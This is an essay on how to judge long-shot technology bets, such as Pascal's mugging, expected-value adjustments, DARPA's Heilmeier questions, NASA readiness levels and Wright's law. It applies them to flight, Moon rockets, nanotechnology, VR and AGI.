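In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) shows how a large enough promise can distort the calculation. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is still 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over. However sceptical Pascal is, the mugger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

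GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) offers a way out. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, argues that people should combine a rough estimate with what they already know about similar cases. It asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Suppose the values of past projects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that a new project is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The best estimate is an average of 0 and X in which the less certain figure counts for less:

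best estimate = X / (X² + 1)

The more extravagant a poorly supported claim is, the less it should count. A claim that the project is worth 1 leads to an estimate of 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

This formula is probably too harsh on new technologies, because a few past inventions have been worth far more than a bell curve would predict. But an investor should still trust a payoff less if its size is the main argument for the bet.

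Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that the problem remains even without expected value, because it affects any theory that permits taking an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. Such a theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff. The alternative is a theory that sometimes requires turning down enormous gains to avoid a very slight extra risk, which is also hard to accept.

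John Carmack cited Pascal's mugging when he gave up his full-time role in VR to work on AGI. According to PC Gamer's *John Carmack is stepping back from Oculus to work on artificial intelligence*, he planned to start at home with his son's help, so he risked little besides his own time. Companies that borrow to build data centres risk much more, so they need better evidence.

An investor's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. Open Philanthropy therefore considers the most damage a project could plausibly do, as well as the most good. Bezos similarly recommends making reversible decisions quickly and irreversible ones slowly. A company can cancel a data centre, but it might not be able to undo the release of an AGI.

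### Three questions about the technology

Three questions give a rough idea of how likely a technology is to work:

1. Does something like it already exist?
2. If so, do people understand how it works?
3. Could current methods achieve it without new ideas?

In 1200, people who wanted to fly could answer yes only to the first question, because they could see birds flying but didn't understand how. By 1900, engineers knew much more about how wings produce lift and had gliders that could carry a person, so they could answer yes to the other two as well.

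Molecular nanotechnology also does well. In the 1980s and 1990s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by positioning individual molecules. Enzymes in living cells do something similar, and scientists partly understand them. Extending existing methods also seemed a plausible way to build such machines.

Someone who asked the same questions about AGI twenty years ago might reasonably have compared it to flight in 1200. Brains existed, but nobody understood them well, and existing programs were nowhere near general intelligence. Since then, our understanding of brains has changed less than the abilities of programs.

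### Questions for the people running the project

George Heilmeier, who ran the US military research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions for researchers to answer about every proposed project. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight. Researchers have to explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how people do it today, and what is new about their approach and why it should succeed. They also have to say who would care, what the risks are, how much the project will cost and how long it will take. Finally, they have to propose mid-term and final "exams" to check for success.

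An AI company would have trouble with several of these. It cannot set a final exam for AGI until it chooses a definition. If its new approach is to use more computing power, scaling laws give it good reason to expect a lower prediction loss, but not necessarily AGI.

A mid-term exam can turn a bad bet into a good one. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of returning $800 million. Paying for all of it at once loses $20 million on average. Now suppose the first $10 million pays for an experiment that reveals whether the project will work. The investor spends the other $90 million only if the answer is yes, so her average profit is

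0.1 × ($800 million − $90 million) − $10 million = $61 million

The chance of success is still 10%, but she no longer spends $90 million on projects that were going to fail. Real experiments are rarely this conclusive, and they help her only if she would act on a bad result. So it matters whether a project's backers have said in advance what would make them stop. AI companies have described dangers that would lead them to pause, but none appears to have named a result that would convince it that its method cannot produce AGI.

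A stopping rule can also be too strict. If everyone had agreed in 1986 to abandon neural networks unless they beat other methods within ten years, the breakthrough of 2012 might not have happened. A sensible rule would have limited spending on them in the meantime.

A technological bet is also better if partial success brings in revenue, as it does for AI companies, because a project with nothing to sell until it is finished depends entirely on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

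Even questions as good as Heilmeier's do not guarantee good answers. Several years after he wrote them, DARPA itself began the large military AI programme of the 1980s, which was supposed to produce self-driving tanks.

### Readiness levels

NASA rates the maturity of a technology on a nine-point scale. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines the current nine. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 3, experiments show that the critical part of the idea works. At level 6, engineers have tested a realistic prototype in conditions like those it will face. At level 9, the finished system has worked in a real mission.

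A major new idea starts at level 1, even if it would improve a technology at level 9. In NASA's example, a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells would start at level 1 while the existing design stayed at level 9. Similarly, chatbots can be at level 9 because hundreds of millions of people use them, even if AGI is at level 1 or 2 because it requires an idea that nobody has tested. If AGI requires only larger versions of current systems, its level is much higher.

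The technology readiness scale measures how far a technology has come, but not how hard the remaining steps are. For example, the nuclear-powered aircraft got as far as working engines on the ground and then stopped. KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)* says the scale works best for complex engineering projects that combine several partly developed technologies, such as aircraft or nuclear plants. The scale is less suited to projects whose parts nobody can list, and AGI may be one of them.

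### Cost trends and Wright's law

Once people are making a product, they can measure how quickly it gets cheaper. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is now known as Wright's law:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. A device that costs $100 after a factory has made 1,000 of them should cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and about $51 after 8,000.

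In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. They used only a few years of data at a time to predict later costs, then checked the predictions against the actual costs. Forecasts from Wright's law were about as accurate as forecasts that assumed costs would fall by a constant percentage every year.

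The two methods usually agree because total production tends to grow at a steady rate. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 11% a year. The test also gave Wright's law an advantage, since the researchers assumed they knew future production, which a real forecaster has to predict. The law also does not prove that making more of a product lowers its cost, because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

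Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the simpler method, which ignores production and extends the trend over time. They made 6,391 forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. The trends were consistent enough to be useful, but the errors grew quickly. If m is the number of past yearly changes used for a forecast and t is the number of years ahead, then in their simplest model the average squared error is proportional to

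t + t²/m

The first term comes from unpredictable events that accumulate over the years, and the second from measuring the trend imperfectly. With m = 5, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at 20 years. At the longest horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

The study excluded 13 other technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear electricity, which became two to three times as expensive in the United States while the price of solar panels fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013. The study therefore shows that costs that are already falling usually keep falling, but not that a new technology's cost will start to fall. It could not include technologies that never worked, because they have no cost to measure.

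AGI has no cost history either, assuming it does not exist yet. The falling cost of computing helps forecast whether companies could afford to build and run an AGI once someone has found a method, but it is little help in forecasting whether anyone will find one.

### The criteria applied to six cases

The table applies these criteria to four older bets and to AGI at two dates. The readiness levels and many of the other answers are rough judgments. The table leaves out Wright's law because most of these technologies were not yet on sale.

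| | Powered flight, 1900 | Moon rockets, 1950 | Molecular nanotechnology, 1990s | VR, 2014 | AGI, 2016 | AGI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does something like it exist? | Yes, birds | No | Yes, enzymes | Yes, earlier headsets | Yes, brains | Yes, brains |
| Do people understand how it works? | Mostly | Yes, in theory | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Could known methods achieve it? | Probably | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Doubtful | Disputed |
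| Readiness level | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 or 2 | Disputed |
| Does partial success pay? | Barely | Yes, missiles and satellites | Yes, better materials | Yes, games | Yes | Yes |
| Will people pay what it costs? | Uncertain | Not yet | Probably | Uncertain | Probably | Probably |
| Have backers said what would make them stop? | No known rule | No Moon programme yet | No large programme | No known rule | No known rule | For safety, but not for failure |
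| Outcome | Flew in 1903 | Landed people in 1969 | Not built by 2026 | Works, but sells poorly | Not built by 2026, by most definitions | Unknown |

The main dispute about AGI today is whether known methods could achieve it. People who think so cite the rapid growth in what AI systems can do. Many researchers doubt it, including most of those who answered the AAAI's 2025 survey. The dispute extends to AGI's readiness level, which depends on whether AGI is a larger version of a working system or a new idea at level 1.

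### Aeroplanes don't fly to the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks human-level AI needs a new idea that is still missing. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares the first decades of AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects today's AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and improving aeroplanes could not get people there. They had to invent rockets, which work on different principles.

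Altitude records show how misleading a trend can be in such a case. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 reached about 3 metres, and by 1938 the record for an aeroplane was 17 kilometres, so altitude had doubled about every 2.8 years. If the trend had continued, an aeroplane would have reached the Moon, 384,000 kilometres away, in about 1979. But wings need air for lift and ordinary engines need it to burn fuel, and in 1977 the record for a jet was only 37.7 kilometres.

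The forecast was completely wrong about aeroplanes but too pessimistic about the Moon, because rockets took people there in 1969. Someone who rejects a forecast of AGI because today's method will reach a limit still has to consider how soon another method might replace it.

Brooks argues that nobody can yet know what human-level intelligence requires. He compares our position to that of people two hundred years ago, who could not have calculated whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough to reach orbit. Such rockets probably could not reach orbit if the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, because gravity at its surface would be twice as strong.

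Brooks's analogy explains how AI could keep improving without becoming AGI, but it isn't evidence that this will happen. He admits that he held his view first and then looked for an analogy to fit it. Engineers can explain exactly why an aeroplane cannot fly in a vacuum, but nobody has shown that today's AI faces a similar barrier. Sceptics have suggested several, such as an inability to learn new rules, but the latest results on ARC-AGI-3 cast doubt on that one. An inability to keep learning from experience and a lack of good judgment in open-ended research are more plausible barriers.

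A reader of Brooks's post objected that only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, whereas many useful systems lie between today's AI and human-level intelligence. Researchers could learn from each of these systems, and some might become parts of the eventual human-level one. The reader preferred to compare AI to synthesizing the substances found in living things. Many people once thought this required a special vital force, but chemists gradually learned to make more and more complicated substances.

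### Would the criteria have worked?

None of the criteria separates flight and Moon rockets from the two disappointments in the table. The criterion of whether something similar already exists would have counted against Moon rockets, because nothing in nature flies to the Moon, and in favour of Drexler's nanotechnology, which still has not arrived. Few people have spent heavily on it, though, so we do not know what a serious attempt would have achieved.

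VR, the most mature of the four technologies in the year chosen, would have passed on the readiness scale. Its developers did make it work, but the scale does not measure whether people want it. Asking who would pay might have caught this problem, but it would also have counted against Moon rockets in 1950. No government was willing to pay for a landing until 1961, when competition with the Soviet Union led the United States to commit to one.

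Requiring partial success to be profitable would have counted against powered flight, since few people made money from gliders. Requiring strong evidence in advance can do just as much harm. Open Philanthropy warns against any rule that would systematically exclude the greatest successes, and gives the example of Katharine McCormick, who reportedly paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill on her own when the subject was too controversial for most other funders. But for every donor like her, there may be many much less famous ones who ignored the lack of evidence and wasted their money.

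#### The effect of hindsight

Hindsight also affects the answers in the table by making it easy to say that flight needed no new ideas after 1900. In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements, because published figures for lift did not match their gliders' performance. In 1902 they added a movable rudder, which let them control their turns. Anyone who considers these new ideas would change the answer about known methods to no.

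A careful judge in 1900 might also have backed the wrong team. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unpiloted steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896, and the US War Department gave him $50,000 to build a full-sized version. It crashed into the Potomac River twice in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had spent about $1,000. A judge who backed Langley would have been right that flight was coming but wrong about who would achieve it, and investors in AI could make the same mistake.

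Four finished cases are far too few to test seven criteria. If a coin toss decided whether each case met a criterion, the results would match all four outcomes one time in 16. With seven such criteria, there is a 36% chance that at least one would match all four. A proper test would require rating many unfinished technologies now and waiting decades for the outcomes.

Until someone does this, the criteria are more useful for finding a bet's weakest point than for predicting whether it will succeed. For VR that point was demand, for Moon rockets in 1950 it was willingness to pay, and for AGI it is the method.

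### Experts who said it could not be done

Some experts have denied that a technology was possible shortly before it arrived, so asking them is not a reliable substitute for a list of criteria. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Within weeks the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and nine years later Enrico Fermi's team produced one.

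Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing particles at atoms and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Szilard realised that if one splitting atom released particles that split others, the process could sustain itself. He did not know which element would do this, and had to wait until other scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Rutherford's evidence was good, but it could not show how soon somebody would have a better idea.

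Even the people developing a technology can be too pessimistic about it. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Experts can also misjudge what people will pay for. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge", partly because he doubted that anyone would put up enough money. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite the following year.

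These stories are famous because the experts were wrong, and correct denials are much less memorable. For example, many neuroscientists correctly considered the Human Brain Project's main goal far-fetched from the start. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

An expert's dismissal of a technology should make it seem less likely, but not impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that experts dismiss 30% of the technologies that arrive within 20 years and 90% of those that do not. A dismissal is then three times as likely for a technology that will not arrive in that time, so it lowers a 50% forecast of arrival to 25%.

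An expert's denial should also lower a forecast more when the expert's reasons rule out more methods. Rutherford's reasons applied to only one way of releasing energy from atoms. Similarly, an argument that language models cannot become AGI does not apply to other kinds of AI. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine could ever be generally intelligent, and their argument would rule out every kind of AI if it were sound.
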